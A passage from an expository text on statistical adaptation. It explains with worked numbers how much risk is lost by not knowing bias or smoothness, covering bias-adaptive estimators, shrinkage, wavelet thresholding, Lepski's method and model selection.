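The average of 10,000 normal readings with standard deviation 1 has an error of 0.01 whatever the true mean is. A method whose error is only 0.0001 when the true mean is 0 must do worse than the average when the mean is 0.030. For n such readings, the factor I is exp(nΔ²/2), which here is exp(10,000 × 0.0009/2) = exp(4.5), or about 90. The method's error at 0.030 is therefore at least 0.030 − 0.0001 × 90 = 0.021. This is more than twice the error of the average, so the method's risk is more than four times as large.

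The researcher can repeat this for other true means and keep the strongest result. The table shows that result for three methods, each more accurate at 0 than the one before.

| Error when the mean is 0 | True mean that gives the strongest bound | Smallest possible error there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 0.0001 | 0.027 | 0.023 |
| 0.000001 | 0.040 | 0.037 |

The error elsewhere grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the improvement at 0. This growth produces the logarithmic factor for curves of unknown smoothness. The same trade-off affects Hodges' estimator, which equals zero whenever the average is close to zero.

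The bound also gives a minimum cost of adaptation. Suppose the true mean is within 0.0001 of zero in one regime and can be anything in the other. The oracle can answer 0 in the first regime, with an error of at most 0.0001, and use the average in the second, with an error of 0.01. Suppose a method's error is at most k times the oracle's in both regimes. If the true mean is 0.0245, I is about 20, so the bound requires 0.01k ≥ 0.0245 − 0.0001k × 20, which means k is at least 2.04. Squaring k to compare risks gives a cost of adaptation of at least 4.

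*A constrained risk inequality for general losses* (Duchi and Ruan, 2018) extends the bound to other measures of error, including the chance of a large miss. The average of the 10,000 readings misses the true mean by more than 0.01 about 32 per cent of the time. If another method does so only 0.01 per cent of the time when the true mean is 0, the inequality implies that it misses by at least 0.01 at least 86 per cent of the time when the true mean is 0.02.

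The actual errors must be somewhat larger than these minimums. Brown and Low show that a method can meet their bound exactly only if the likelihood ratio takes just two values, one of them zero. With normal readings, the ratio takes a continuous range of values.

### Problems that neither check settles

Shihab and Habib note that none of their three results is a complete test. Adaptation may still cost nothing, as it does for the symmetric centre, when the rescaling argument fails, and it may still be costly when a lower bound is 1 or less.

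With the safe and precise instruments, for example, the precise reading centres on 0 both when θ = 0 and b = 0 and when θ = t and b = −t, so only the safe reading helps to distinguish these two truths. Whatever t we choose, the second bound shows only that the cost is at least about 0.5, which we already knew because a cost can't be below 1. But in a similar problem, where the precise estimate has 41 per cent of the safe one's variance, Armstrong and colleagues calculate that the best adaptive method's risk must be as much as 44 per cent above the oracle's. Bounds from two truths lose constant factors, so they are better at detecting costs that grow with the sample than moderate costs like this one.

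Comparing two truths at a time can also be misleading when there are many possible truths. Compton and Valiant construct symmetric distributions by removing a random half of the small intervals that make up a uniform distribution. Any two nearby centres are easy to tell apart, but even an oracle that knows which intervals are missing can't estimate the centre as accurately as the two-truth comparison implies. A researcher who used that comparison to calculate the oracle's risk would overestimate how much accuracy is lost by not knowing the shape.

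Stein's condition can also be too optimistic. Wellner describes Ritov and Bickel's 1990 study of estimating the average value of a density, weighted by the density itself. According to the information calculation, the error should shrink like 1/√n, but for some distributions every estimator's error shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

The answer can also depend on how one measures error. *Nonparametric estimation over shrinking neighborhoods* studies estimators of a smooth curve that are unusually accurate when the truth is one particular curve. Such an estimator can't also have the best worst-case rate over all the curves allowed if the loss is the error at a single point, but it can if the loss is the error over a large enough stretch of the curve.

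## Combining a precise but possibly biased estimate with a safe one

For the two instruments, comparing pairs of truths gave no useful figure for the cost of adaptation, but the researcher can get one by computing the best adaptive estimator directly. Armstrong and colleagues show how to do this for any pair of estimates in which the unrestricted one is unbiased and the restricted one is more precise but has an unknown bias, b. The researcher needs the two estimates, their standard errors (the standard deviations of their sampling errors) and the covariance between the estimates, which measures how much their sampling errors move together. The method treats the estimates as normally distributed, which is a good approximation in large samples.

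Her only evidence about the bias is still the gap between the two, meaning the restricted estimate minus the unrestricted one.

### Subtracting an estimate of the bias

With the two instruments, the best estimate when b = 0 is the 0.2/0.8 average, whose bias is 0.8b. The researcher can estimate b from the gap and subtract the corresponding amount:

estimate of θ = 0.2/0.8 average − 0.8 × (estimate of b).

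Suppose the safe reading is 10 and the precise one is 11, so the average is 10.8 and the gap is 1. If she estimates b as 0, her answer is 10.8. If she uses the gap as her estimate of b, her answer is 10, the safe reading. The methods below all have this form and differ only in how they turn the gap into an estimate of b.

Armstrong and colleagues show that she loses nothing by considering only such methods, because adding 5 to both readings should add 5 to the answer. θ then drops out of the problem and only b remains.

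The errors in the average and in the gap are independent, so the risk has two separate parts:

risk = 0.2 + 0.64 × (mean squared error of the estimate of b).

The gap has variance 1.25, so using it as the estimate of b gives a risk of 0.2 + 0.64 × 1.25 = 1, the same as the safe reading. Always estimating b as 0 gives 0.2 + 0.64b², the risk of the average. The problem is therefore to estimate b from a single noisy reading of it.

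### When she knows a bound on the bias

If the researcher is sure that b lies between −1 and 1, she can use the minimax estimator for that range. One way to find it is to imagine an opponent who wants her error to be large and draws b at random from a distribution she knows. Her best estimate is then the average of the possible values of b, weighted by their probabilities given the gap. The distribution that makes the error of this best estimate largest is called the least favourable prior, and the best estimate under that prior is the minimax estimator.

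For this bound, the opponent's best strategy is to choose b = 1 or b = −1 with equal probability. A gap of 1 is about five times as likely if b = 1 as if b = −1, so the probability that b = 1 given this gap is 0.83. The estimate of b is then 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, and the estimate of θ is 10.8 − 0.8 × 0.66 = 10.27. This method's worst-case risk is about 0.53, slightly below the 0.56 of the best weighted average.

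The method relies completely on the bound on b. If the readings are 10 and 14, the gap is 3.6 times its standard deviation, which is strong evidence that b is not between −1 and 1. But the method never estimates b above 1, so it subtracts at most 0.8 from the average of 13.2 and gives about 12.4. If b is 4, its answers are too high by about 2.4 on average.

A researcher who is unsure of the bound on the bias can report the minimax estimate for several bounds. Readers can then see how much the estimate depends on the bound, but she is left with several estimates instead of one.

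### When she has no bound

The adaptive estimator has the smallest possible worst ratio to the oracle's risk, and the researcher can check that ratio one value of b at a time. Dividing the risk by a number is the same as dividing every loss by it, so the adaptive estimator is an ordinary minimax estimator, with no bound on b, for a new loss:

new loss = squared error / (oracle's risk when the bound equals the size of b).

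The new loss penalises errors most where the oracle's risk is lowest. With the two instruments, that risk is 0.2 at b = 0, so the loss multiplies a squared error there by 5. The multiplier is about 1.9 at b = 1 and about 1 for very large b.

The game with the opponent works for this loss too, and a computer can solve it in four steps.

1. Calculate the oracle's risk for each possible bound.
2. Choose a probability for each value of b on a fine grid.
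3. Find the researcher's best reply. For each gap, it is again an average of the values of b, but each value now also has a weight of one over the oracle's risk.
4. Calculate her average new loss, and change the probabilities until it is as large as possible.

The final probabilities are the least favourable prior, the reply to them is the adaptive estimator, and the average new loss is the cost of adaptation. The average loss in step 4 is a concave function of the probabilities, so an answer that small changes can't improve is the best one. Armstrong and colleagues did not prove that a least favourable prior exists when b has no limit, but they report that the search reliably converges and that the answer stabilizes as the grid becomes finer and wider.

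Once the gap is divided by its standard deviation, the solution depends on only one number, the variance of the best combination at b = 0 divided by the variance of the safe estimate. For the two instruments this ratio is 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues solved the problem for many values of the ratio and published a lookup table, so users can interpolate between the nearest entries instead of running the search themselves.

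### Testing first, or shrinking the gap

Researchers often test for bias and then choose an estimate. If the gap is within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, they treat b as 0 and use the precise combination. Otherwise they use the safe estimate. Statisticians call this a pre-test estimator.

Soft thresholding instead moves the gap toward zero by a fixed amount, the threshold, and estimates b as 0 if the gap is smaller than that. For most pairs of estimates, Armstrong and colleagues give an approximate formula for the best threshold, in standard deviations of the gap:

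threshold = 0.45 − 0.24 × log(variance ratio).

For the two instruments, this threshold is about 0.84 standard deviations, or 0.93 in the units of the readings. When the readings differ by more than 0.93, the answer is the safe reading moved 0.75 toward the precise one. If the safe reading is 10, for example, the answer is 10.75 whether the precise reading is 11 or 13.

The test is much less smooth, because its estimate jumps when the gap between the two readings passes about 2.19. If the safe reading is 10 and the precise one is 12.19, she reports their weighted average, 11.75, but if the precise one is 12.20, she reports 10.

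The table shows the risk of both methods. The oracle in the last column is again limited to weighted averages.

| Size of b | Safe reading | Test, then choose | Soft thresholding | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.55 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.99 |

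Testing does worst when the bias is moderate, large enough to cause serious errors but too small to detect reliably. At b = 2 the test misses the bias about 57 per cent of the time. The researcher then uses an average that is off by 1.6, and these cases alone add about 1.5 to the risk. Even when the test detects the bias, the safe reading tends to be less accurate than usual, because an error in that reading often helped push the gap past the cutoff. If the bias is very large, the test always detects it and the risk falls back to 1.

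Soft thresholding does worst when the bias is large. Because it always moves the safe reading toward the precise one, it is then off by 0.75, which gives a risk of 1 + 0.75² = 1.56. Its risk is higher than the test's when b is 4 or more, but stays well below the test's peak of about 2.2.

### Newspapers and voter turnout

Armstrong and colleagues apply these methods to a 2011 study by Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, who asked whether newspapers raised turnout in US presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. Their regression compared changes in turnout with changes in the number of newspapers across counties. It implies that an extra newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09.

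The regression assumes that a newspaper has the same effect in every county and year. If the effect varies, it estimates a weighted combination of the different effects. Clément de Chaisemartin and Xavier D'Haultfœuille estimated that 46 per cent of the weights were negative, so the result could be far from a typical effect. They proposed an estimator without negative weights, which gives 0.43 with a standard error of 0.14. The regression is therefore the restricted estimate and theirs is the unrestricted one.

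The soft-thresholded estimate takes four steps to calculate by hand.

1. The gap is 0.26 − 0.43 = −0.17.
2. If the regression uses the data as efficiently as possible when b = 0, which is nearly true here, the variance of the gap is the difference between the two variances. Its standard deviation is √(0.14² − 0.09²), or about 0.107.
3. The threshold is 0.64 standard deviations, or about 0.07. Moving the gap toward zero by that amount gives an estimated bias of −0.10.
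4. Subtracting the bias from the regression estimate gives 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36.

Armstrong and colleagues also get 0.36 for soft thresholding, and 0.36 for the optimal adaptive rule. The gap is 1.6 standard deviations from zero in the hand calculation and 1.75 in theirs, which uses the actual covariance. Both are below 1.96, so the test finds no significant bias and the researcher would report 0.26.

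The next table gives each method's worst excess, the largest percentage by which its risk exceeds the oracle's across all sizes of bias. It also shows how far the method's risk can rise above that of the safe estimate.

| Method | Estimate | Worst excess over oracle | Largest increase over safe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe estimate alone | 0.43 | 145% | 0% |
| Test, then choose | 0.24 | 134% | 87% |
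| Soft thresholding | 0.36 | 46% | 25% |
| Optimal adaptive rule | 0.36 | 44% | 39% |

When the test detects no bias, this table uses the most precise combination of the two estimates, 0.24. A 2023 version of the work instead uses the regression estimate, 0.26, and the test's worst excess there is 118 per cent. In both versions, the test's worst excess is more than twice that of the adaptive rules.

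Lowering the test's cutoff helps, but not enough. The smallest possible worst excess is 82 per cent, at a cutoff of 1.43. The gap of 1.75 is above that cutoff, so the test would pick 0.43 instead of 0.24, and the answer would depend heavily on an arbitrary convention for choosing the cutoff.

Soft thresholding is only 2 percentage points worse than the optimal rule on the main measure, and its risk rises less when the bias is large, so Armstrong and colleagues prefer it here. Bickel had already found it close to optimal when the only cases considered are no bias and unlimited bias. Another simple method, by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, multiplies the gap by t²/(t² + 1), where t is the gap in standard deviations. It gives 0.38. Its risk is lower than that of soft thresholding when the bias is large, but its worst excess is 68 per cent.

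None of the adaptive estimates has an ordinary standard error, because their variability depends on b, which the data can't determine precisely. This also makes it hard to build confidence intervals around them.

### How the cost grows with the difference in precision

The newspaper estimates differ moderately in precision. Armstrong and colleagues also study a pair that differ less and a pair that differ enormously.

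The closer pair of estimates comes from a 2018 study of how an unexpected hospital stay affects what insured Americans in their fifties pay for medical care. One estimate allows for spending that was already rising before the stay and gives $2,217 with a standard error of $257. The other assumes no such trend and gives $2,409 with a standard error of $221. Soft thresholding combines them into an estimate of $2,287.

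The other pair comes from Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger's 1991 study of how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. A plain regression gives about 7.1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. This estimate may be biased, because more able people may both stay in school longer and earn more. The safe estimate uses only the differences in schooling between men born in the first quarter of the year and men born later, which should remove the bias if quarter of birth affects earnings only through schooling. The safe estimate is 10.2 per cent, but its standard error is 2.39 points, about 80 times larger.

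| Example | Safe variance ÷ variance of best combination at b = 0 | Worst excess: safe estimate alone | Worst excess: test, then choose | Worst excess: soft thresholding | Worst excess: optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 1.4 | 38% | 68% | 15% | 15% |
| Newspapers | 2.4 | 145% | 118% | 46% | 44% |
| Schooling | about 6,300 | 634,577% | 17,882% | 537% | 493% |

In the hospital example, testing has a larger worst excess than ignoring the restricted estimate. In the schooling example, the test's excess is enormous because, even when b = 0, the test wrongly rejects the regression 5 per cent of the time and switches to an estimate whose variance is thousands of times larger. The published percentages for schooling are rough, and the rounded standard errors imply an excess for the test about ten times larger than the published one. With either figure, testing is far worse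 than the adaptive rules.

The adaptive rule does worse relative to the oracle when the difference in precision is larger, because it loses more by ignoring the restricted estimate. To come close to the oracle when b = 0, it must rely heavily on that estimate, which requires a high threshold. A high threshold also leaves larger biases in the estimate. The threshold for schooling is 2.07, so the risk of soft thresholding can reach about 1 + 2.07² = 5.3 times that of the safe estimate.

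Armstrong and colleagues prove that the cost of adaptation approaches twice the logarithm of the variance ratio as that ratio grows without limit. In the limit, squaring the ratio therefore only doubles the cost. By contrast, a researcher who always uses the safe estimate has a worst-case ratio to the oracle equal to the variance ratio.

In the schooling example, the gap between the two estimates is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero, so the test, soft thresholding and the optimal rule all give the regression's 7.1 per cent. Their agreement is weak evidence that the regression is unbiased. An ability bias of 3 percentage points would be economically important, but it is little more than one standard error of the safe estimate. Someone who suspects such a bias has good reason to reject the 7.1 per cent figure, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest limiting the worst-case risk in cases like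 this.

### Two restricted estimates

The same approach works with more than one restricted estimate. Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a US job training programme compared the estimate from a randomised experiment with estimates that used people outside the experiment as the comparison group. The experimental estimate is that training raised yearly earnings by $1,794, with a standard error of $668. Replacing the experiment's control group with a large survey sample gives $794, and keeping only the survey members who most resemble the trainees gives $1,362.

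Armstrong and colleagues assume that the second comparison group is less biased than the first. They therefore consider three regimes: neither group causes bias, only the first does, or both do. The adaptive estimate is $1,597. The table gives each risk as a multiple of the experiment's risk.

| Regime | Oracle | Adaptive estimate | Test, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group causes bias | 0.793 | 0.855 | 0.800 |
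| Only the first does | 0.858 | 0.925 | 0.993 |
| Both do | 1.000 | 1.077 | 1.475 |

The adaptive estimate's risk is about 8 per cent above the oracle's in every regime. The test's risk is close to the oracle's in the first regime but 47.5 per cent above it in the third. The adaptive estimate stays close to the oracle partly because the survey samples add little precision and partly because it has only three regimes to adapt to.

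### Other uses of the gap

*Adapting to Misspecification* appeared in the November 2025 issue of *Econometrica*, according to EconPapers. Researchers have since extended its approach and proposed alternatives.

Andrews and colleagues replace the bound on b with a penalty. Their researcher considers many ways the model could be wrong, but gives less weight to those that make the data look very different from what the model implies. Two simple rules, soft thresholding and the t²/(t² + threshold) method, do nearly as well as their flexible one, whether the robust estimate has two or six times the variance of the precise one. This suggests that the success of soft thresholding doesn't depend on describing misspecification as a bound. But their calculations cover only a single unknown quantity and a single check on the model.

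*Integrating Diagnostic Checks into Estimation* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2026) proposes removing from an estimate whatever part a diagnostic check can predict, instead of using the check to choose between estimates. For example, suppose that by chance the treated group in a randomised trial earned $100 more than the control group before the trial. If each extra dollar of earlier income goes with 50 cents more in the final outcome, the researcher subtracts $50 from the estimated effect. In a 2024 trial that had comfortably passed all its checks, the method reduced the standard error by as much as a sample about 10 per cent larger would have. The adjusted estimate has the same distribution in large samples whether or not the check passes, so reporting only the trials that pass doesn't distort it.

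Sarfati and Vilfort prove that their method has the smallest worst-case squared error among linear adjustments. For the two instruments, with the gap as the diagnostic check, their adjustment turns the safe reading into the 0.2/0.8 average, however large the gap is. That average has unlimited risk if b can be anything. Their result is still consistent with those above, because they limit the total amount of misspecification but let it affect any estimate, including the safe one. Under that assumption, a noisier estimate also has a larger worst-case bias, so the most precise combination has both the smallest variance and the smallest worst-case bias. A researcher who trusts the safe estimate should therefore use an adaptive rule, and one who has no more reason to trust it than the other should consider Sarfati and Vilfort's adjustment.

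The gap can also show how much freedom a researcher had in choosing what to report. Kaido notes that recent empirical papers rarely report formal specification tests, and suggests this is partly because a test can reveal a problem without showing how to fix it. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) recommend reporting one such test statistic, Lars Hansen's J, more widely as a measure of the researcher's freedom. With one restricted and one unrestricted estimate, J is the square of the gap in standard deviations. The paper proves that in large samples J measures the range of estimates a researcher could get, at a given standard error, by changing how she weights the data.

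In the newspaper example, the most precise combination is 0.24, with a standard error of 0.09. The gap is 1.75 standard deviations from zero. A researcher willing to accept a standard error of 0.14 could report anything from about 0.05 to 0.43. If the gap had been 0.5 standard deviations, the range would have been about 0.19 to 0.29.

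## Choosing among many models or degrees of smoothness

With two instruments, the researcher had one unknown to allow for, the bias, and one noisy estimate of it. Often she has much more to choose, such as how much to shrink a hundred estimates, which of a thousand coefficients to keep, or how far to smooth a curve. She may also have much more data to guide each choice. How far an adaptive method falls short of the oracle depends on both. The gap can be close to zero or grow slowly with the number of candidates, and in one case below no method can do nearly as well as the oracle.

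### One weight for a whole list

Take again 100 unknown quantities, with one reading of each and noise variance 1, and suppose she multiplies every reading by the same weight w. The noise contributes 100w² to the total risk. Shrinking contributes (1 − w)² × S, where S is the sum of the squares of the true values. The best weight is

w = S/(100 + S) = 1 − 100/(100 + S).

If S is 100, the best weight is 0.5, which gives the oracle's risk of 50.

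She doesn't know S, but she doesn't need to know it separately. The squares of the readings add up to 100 + S on average, so she can put their actual sum in the denominator. The James–Stein estimator does this, with 98 in place of 100 because the reciprocal of a noisy sum is slightly too large on average:

weight = 1 − 98/(sum of squared readings).

If this comes out negative, she uses zero.

With S = 100, the sum of squared readings has mean 200 and standard deviation 24.5, so the weight usually falls between about 0.44 and 0.56. An error of that size has little effect on the risk, since a fixed weight of 0.56 would have a risk of 50.7. By Johnstone's inequality, the James–Stein estimator's risk here is at most 51.5, just within the general limit of 2 above the oracle's risk.

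The allowance of 2 doesn't depend on how many quantities there are, so it matters more when there are few. For three quantities whose squares add up to 3, the oracle's risk is 1.5 and the bound is 2.75, only slightly below the raw readings' risk of 3. Adaptation adds little risk with 100 quantities because all 100 readings help to determine a single number.

### Which coefficients to keep

A common weight works badly when a few values are large and the rest are zero. Suppose five of 1,024 quantities equal 10 and the others are zero. The best common weight is about 0.33, and its total risk is 336. An oracle that may keep or drop each reading separately has a total risk of only 5. Keeping a reading adds the noise variance, 1, to the risk, while dropping it adds the square of the true value, and the oracle chooses whichever is smaller.

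Lists like this arise when a statistician rewrites a curve in terms of wavelets, which are short waves of different widths at different places. The simplest kind records differences between neighbouring averages. For 1,024 evenly spaced readings of a curve, the first coefficient is the overall average. The next compares the left half with the right half, the next two do the same within each half, and so on for ten levels, the last of which has 512 coefficients. With the right scaling, each coefficient has the same noise variance as a raw reading, and the errors are independent. If the curve is flat apart from one jump, a difference is nonzero only if the jump falls inside its stretch of the curve. At most one difference per level is therefore nonzero, which together with the overall average makes at most 11 nonzero coefficients out of 1,024.

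Donoho and Johnstone's rule applies soft thresholding to each coefficient, with a threshold λ equal to the noise standard deviation times √(2 log n). For n = 1,024 and unit noise, λ is 3.72. If all the true values were zero, the chance that any observed coefficient would exceed λ in absolute value is only about 18 per cent. Earlier sections used a bound on the rule's risk without proving it. The proof takes five steps.

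1. Suppose the true value is zero. The rule errs only when the noise exceeds λ, and then only by the excess. The normal density at λ + u is at most exp(−λ²/2) times the density at u, so the risk is at most exp(−λ²/2), which is 1/n.
2. If the true value is µ, the risk is at most µ² higher than that, because the risk never rises faster than µ² does. It is therefore at most 1/n + µ².
3. Whatever µ is, the risk is at most 1 + λ² = 2 log n + 1. The noise contributes 1, and the rule moves the reading by at most λ, in a direction that tends to offset the noise.
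4. The oracle's risk is the smaller of µ² and 1. If µ is between −1 and 1, use step 2, and otherwise use step 3. Either way, the rule's risk is at most (2 log n + 1) × (1/n + oracle's risk).
5. Adding up all n coefficients gives

total risk ≤ (2 log n + 1) × (1 + oracle's total risk).

For n = 1,024 the factor is 14.9. With five values of 10, the bound is 89 and the actual risk is about 74, because the rule moves each large reading 3.72 toward zero. For the curve with one jump, the bound is 178, compared with a risk of 1,024 for the raw readings.

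The factor is large, but for large n no method can improve on 2 log n in the worst case. Johnstone explains that rare real values look like the extremes of the noise. Suppose there are a million quantities, each with a 14-in-a-million chance of being 4 and otherwise zero. About 32 of the zeros will produce a reading above 4 by chance. A reading of exactly 4 has only about a 4 per cent chance of coming from a real value, so the best estimate is close to zero. If the value is in fact 4, that estimate has a squared error of nearly 16, while the oracle's is 1. As n grows, the real values can approach √(2 log n) and still go unnoticed, and the ratio approaches 2 log n.

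This limit applies to values near the threshold. When the five real values are 10, hard thresholding, which leaves every reading above 3.72 unchanged, has a risk of only about 8. Johnstone also notes that lower thresholds, including ones calculated from the data, reduce the squared error but let more noise through.

### How far to smooth at one point

To estimate a curve's height at one place, a researcher can average the readings in a window around it. A wider window averages away more noise but includes readings from places where the curve has a different height. An oracle that knew how smooth the curve is would choose the width at which these two sources of error are about equal.

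Lepski's method chooses the width from the data.

1. Calculate the average for a series of windows, each half as wide as the one before.
2. Give each window a tolerance, equal to a constant times √(log n) times the standard deviation of its average.
3. Accept a window if its average differs from that of every narrower window by no more than the narrower one's tolerance.
4. Use the widest accepted window.

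Suppose there are 1,024 readings with noise standard deviation 1, and the curve has a rounded peak of height 2 in the middle. The table shows possible averages at the peak, with the constant set to 1 and the narrowest windows left out.

| Readings in window | Average | Standard deviation | Tolerance | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.31 | 0.25 | 0.66 | yes |
| 32 | 2.05 | 0.18 | 0.47 | yes |
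| 64 | 2.12 | 0.13 | 0.33 | yes |
| 128 | 2.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 | yes |
| 256 | 1.93 | 0.06 | 0.16 | yes |
| 512 | 1.62 | 0.04 | 0.12 | no |
| 1,024 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.08 | no |

The window of 512 fails because its average is 0.31 below that of the window of 256, whose tolerance is 0.16. Her estimate is therefore the average over the window of 256, which is 1.93. If the peak is a parabola that lowers the average by 0.1 over 256 readings and by 0.025 over 128, an oracle limited to the same windows would use 128, with a root mean squared error of 0.092 against 0.118 for the window of 256. She went one step too wide because a bias of 0.1 is too small to detect with these tolerances.

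A smaller tolerance would reveal such biases but also produce more false alarms. Lepski, Mammen and Spokoiny (1997), in *Optimal Spatial Adaptation to Inhomogeneous Smoothness*, explain that the rule makes many comparisons, and without the logarithmic factor it would choose windows that are too narrow. Their proof considers two cases. If the chosen window is at least as wide as the ideal one, the two averages must agree to within the tolerance, so the chosen window's average can't be far wrong. If the chosen window is narrower, a chance disagreement must have ruled out the ideal one, and the tolerance makes that rare enough to add little to the risk.

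The cost follows from the tolerance. Using √(log n) standard deviations where the oracle balances against one is like having log n times the noise variance, or n/log n readings in place of n. With a million readings, it is as if she had about 72,000. If s is the degree of smoothness (1 for a bounded slope, 2 for a slope that changes at a bounded speed), the root mean squared error grows by a factor of

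(log n)^(s/(2s+1)).

For a million readings, the logarithmic factor is about 2.4 when s = 1 and 2.9 when s = 2, ignoring constants. The corresponding ratios of risks are the squares of these factors, about 5.8 and 8.2. According to *A new approach to locally adaptive polynomial regression* (2024), a logarithmic factor of this kind is necessary for any method that adapts to every degree of smoothness.

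### A range of smoothness classes

It would be natural to take the largest of these factors as the cost of adaptation over a whole range of smoothness, from s₀ to s₁. Shihab and Habib show that this overstates it. By the constrained-risk bound, a method that is very accurate for smooth curves must do worse on rougher ones, by an amount that depends on the logarithm of the accuracy it gains. If s is close to s₁, there is little accuracy to gain, and at s₁ itself there is none. Lepski and Spokoiny's 1997 method takes advantage of this. Its error exceeds the oracle's by a factor of about

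[(s₁/(2s₁+1) − s/(2s+1)) × log n]^(s/(2s+1)),

or by only a constant factor if this is below 1.

For a range from 1/2 to 2 and a million readings, the plain Lepski formula gives 2.9 at the smooth end, whereas this one gives no logarithmic loss there. At the rough end the two formulas give 1.9 and 1.2. With only two classes to consider, a method can take the whole logarithmic loss in the rougher class and match the oracle's rate in the smoother one. With a continuum, it also has to deal with classes just below s₁, and these turn out to be the hardest. Shihab and Habib prove that the cost, again in root mean squared error, grows like

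(log n/log log n)^(s₁/(2s₁+1)).

For s₁ = 1 and a million readings, that is 1.7 instead of 2.4, before constants.

The difference between the formulas matters mainly in theory. In Shihab and Habib's calculations, the hardest class moves away from the rough end of the range only when n reaches about 10²⁴. When they simulated an ordinary Lepski rule with 1,000 to 1,000,000 observations, its error for the smoothest curves was about twice the oracle's, so a factor of 2 is a better guide than either formula at realistic sample sizes.

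### Error over the whole curve

If the researcher cares about squared error averaged over the whole curve, adapting to unknown smoothness may not raise her risk by even a logarithmic factor. The smoothness of a curve determines how fast its wavelet coefficients shrink from one level to the next. Most levels have many coefficients, so she can estimate their overall size and apply a separate James–Stein weight to each level. With 1,024 readings, eight levels have at least four coefficients, and each adds at most 2 to the risk of an oracle that knows the best weight for every level. Leaving the other four coefficients unshrunk adds at most 4. Her risk therefore exceeds the oracle's by at most 20, compared with a total noise of 1,024.

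Johnstone reports that, for every degree of smoothness, the ratio of this method's worst-case risk to the minimax risk tends to 1 as the noise shrinks, provided that smoothness means a bound on the average squared size of the derivatives. But the estimate at a single point depends on only a few coefficients at each level, which are too few to learn their size from.

The method is less suitable for a curve that is mostly smooth but has a jump or a spike. It applies a single weight to each level, so in a level of 512 coefficients it can't keep the one that records the jump and remove the other 511. Thresholding can do this, and Johnstone shows that its worst-case risk over a much broader family of curves is within a logarithmic factor of the minimax risk. A lower threshold chosen from the data removes that factor.

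Lepski's method also adapts to uneven curves, because it chooses a separate window at every point, narrow near a jump and wide elsewhere. Lepski and colleagues prove that it achieves the best rate over a wide range of such curves if the user sets the widest window according to the true smoothness. If the user doesn't know the smoothness, the method's rate is worse by a logarithmic factor for the more evenly smooth curves.

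They tested the method on four standard curves with 2,048 readings each, including one made of flat blocks and one whose waves get steadily longer, and repeated each simulation 101 times. The constant in the tolerance still affected the results. A value of 1 gave rougher estimates than a value of 2, and they wrote that the choice needed more study. Users of Lepski's method therefore don't have to choose a width for each point, but they still have to choose a constant.

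### Picking from a list of fitted models

The candidates can be any M fitted models, not only windows or weights. For example, they could be regressions with different variables. A simple way to choose is to fit all of them on one part of the data, compare their squared errors on m other observations, and use the one with the smallest error.

The cost of choosing this way grows only with log M. Let d be a model's distance from the truth (the root mean square difference between its predictions and the true averages at the held-out points), and let σ be the noise standard deviation. When we compare two models at distances d₁ and d₂, the chance part of the difference in their average squared errors has a standard deviation of at most 2σ(d₁ + d₂)/√m. Over M comparisons, the largest chance error is typically at most √(2 log M) standard deviations. The worse model can therefore win only if

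d₁² − d₂² ≤ 2σ(d₁ + d₂) × √(2 log M/m).

Dividing both sides by d₁ + d₂ gives

d₁ − d₂ ≤ 2σ√(2 log M/m).

With 1,000 held-out observations and σ = 1, the selected model is at most about 0.14 further from the truth than the best of 10 candidates. This bound rises to 0.19 for 100 candidates and 0.27 for 10,000, so it only doubles when there are a thousand times as many candidates.

*Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (Biau, 2026) bounds the selected model's risk by twice the best model's risk plus a constant times log(eM)/m. The factor of 2 can be smaller. *Aggregated Hold-Out* (2019) has a bound with a factor of (1 + θ)/(1 − θ), which is 1.22 for θ = 0.1, but the remainder grows as θ shrinks. If the best model's risk is much larger than (log M)/m, the ratio of the selected model's risk to the best model's is close to 1. *A survey of cross-validation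 procedures for model selection* (2009) calls a selection rule "efficient" if the ratio of its risk to the oracle's tends to 1 as the sample grows.

Holding out data leaves less for fitting. The alternative is to use all the data both to fit the models and to choose among them, and to add a penalty for complexity, because adding terms never worsens a model's fit to its own data. For a regression built from a list of p possible terms, Johnstone's survey uses a penalty of slightly more than 2 log p noise variances per term. With 10,000 possible terms, a new term has to reduce the sum of squared errors by more than 18.4 noise variances, which means its coefficient must be more than 4.3 standard errors from zero. The resulting risk is at most a constant times log p times the oracle's, plus a small remainder. For some lists of terms, no method can have a factor below 2 log p when p is large. AIC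 uses a penalty of only 2 noise variances per term, however long the list is.

The penalty and the held-out comparison lead to similar increases in error because log p per term adds up to roughly the logarithm of the number of models. For example, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 terms out of 1,000. The natural logarithm of that number is 29.7, or about 6 per term, which is close to log 1,000 = 6.9.

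In large samples, the error added by adaptation is sometimes negligible. Biau considers an outcome that rises with each of d yes-or-no risk factors but depends on only s of them, where s is about log n. Not knowing which factors matter increases the error by about the logarithm of the number of possible subsets, divided by n. With a million patients, 1,000 factors and 14 that matter, this is about 0.00007. Even knowing the right 14 would leave an error of order 1/14, or 0.07, because they can interact in so many ways. Searching for them could still take a great deal of computing, since there are about 10³¹ subsets.

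### Picking one model or mixing several

The bound on the distance between the chosen model and the best model is weak when all the models are far from the truth. Suppose one model always predicts 1, the other always predicts −1, and the outcomes have a true average of 0.0075 with noise standard deviation 1. The first model's risk is lower by 0.03, but with 10,000 observations the second still fits the data better about 23 per cent of the time. Choosing by fit therefore adds about 0.007 to the risk on average, which is about 100 times (log M)/n, or 0.00007 here. Averaging the two models' predictions gives 0, which is far better than either.

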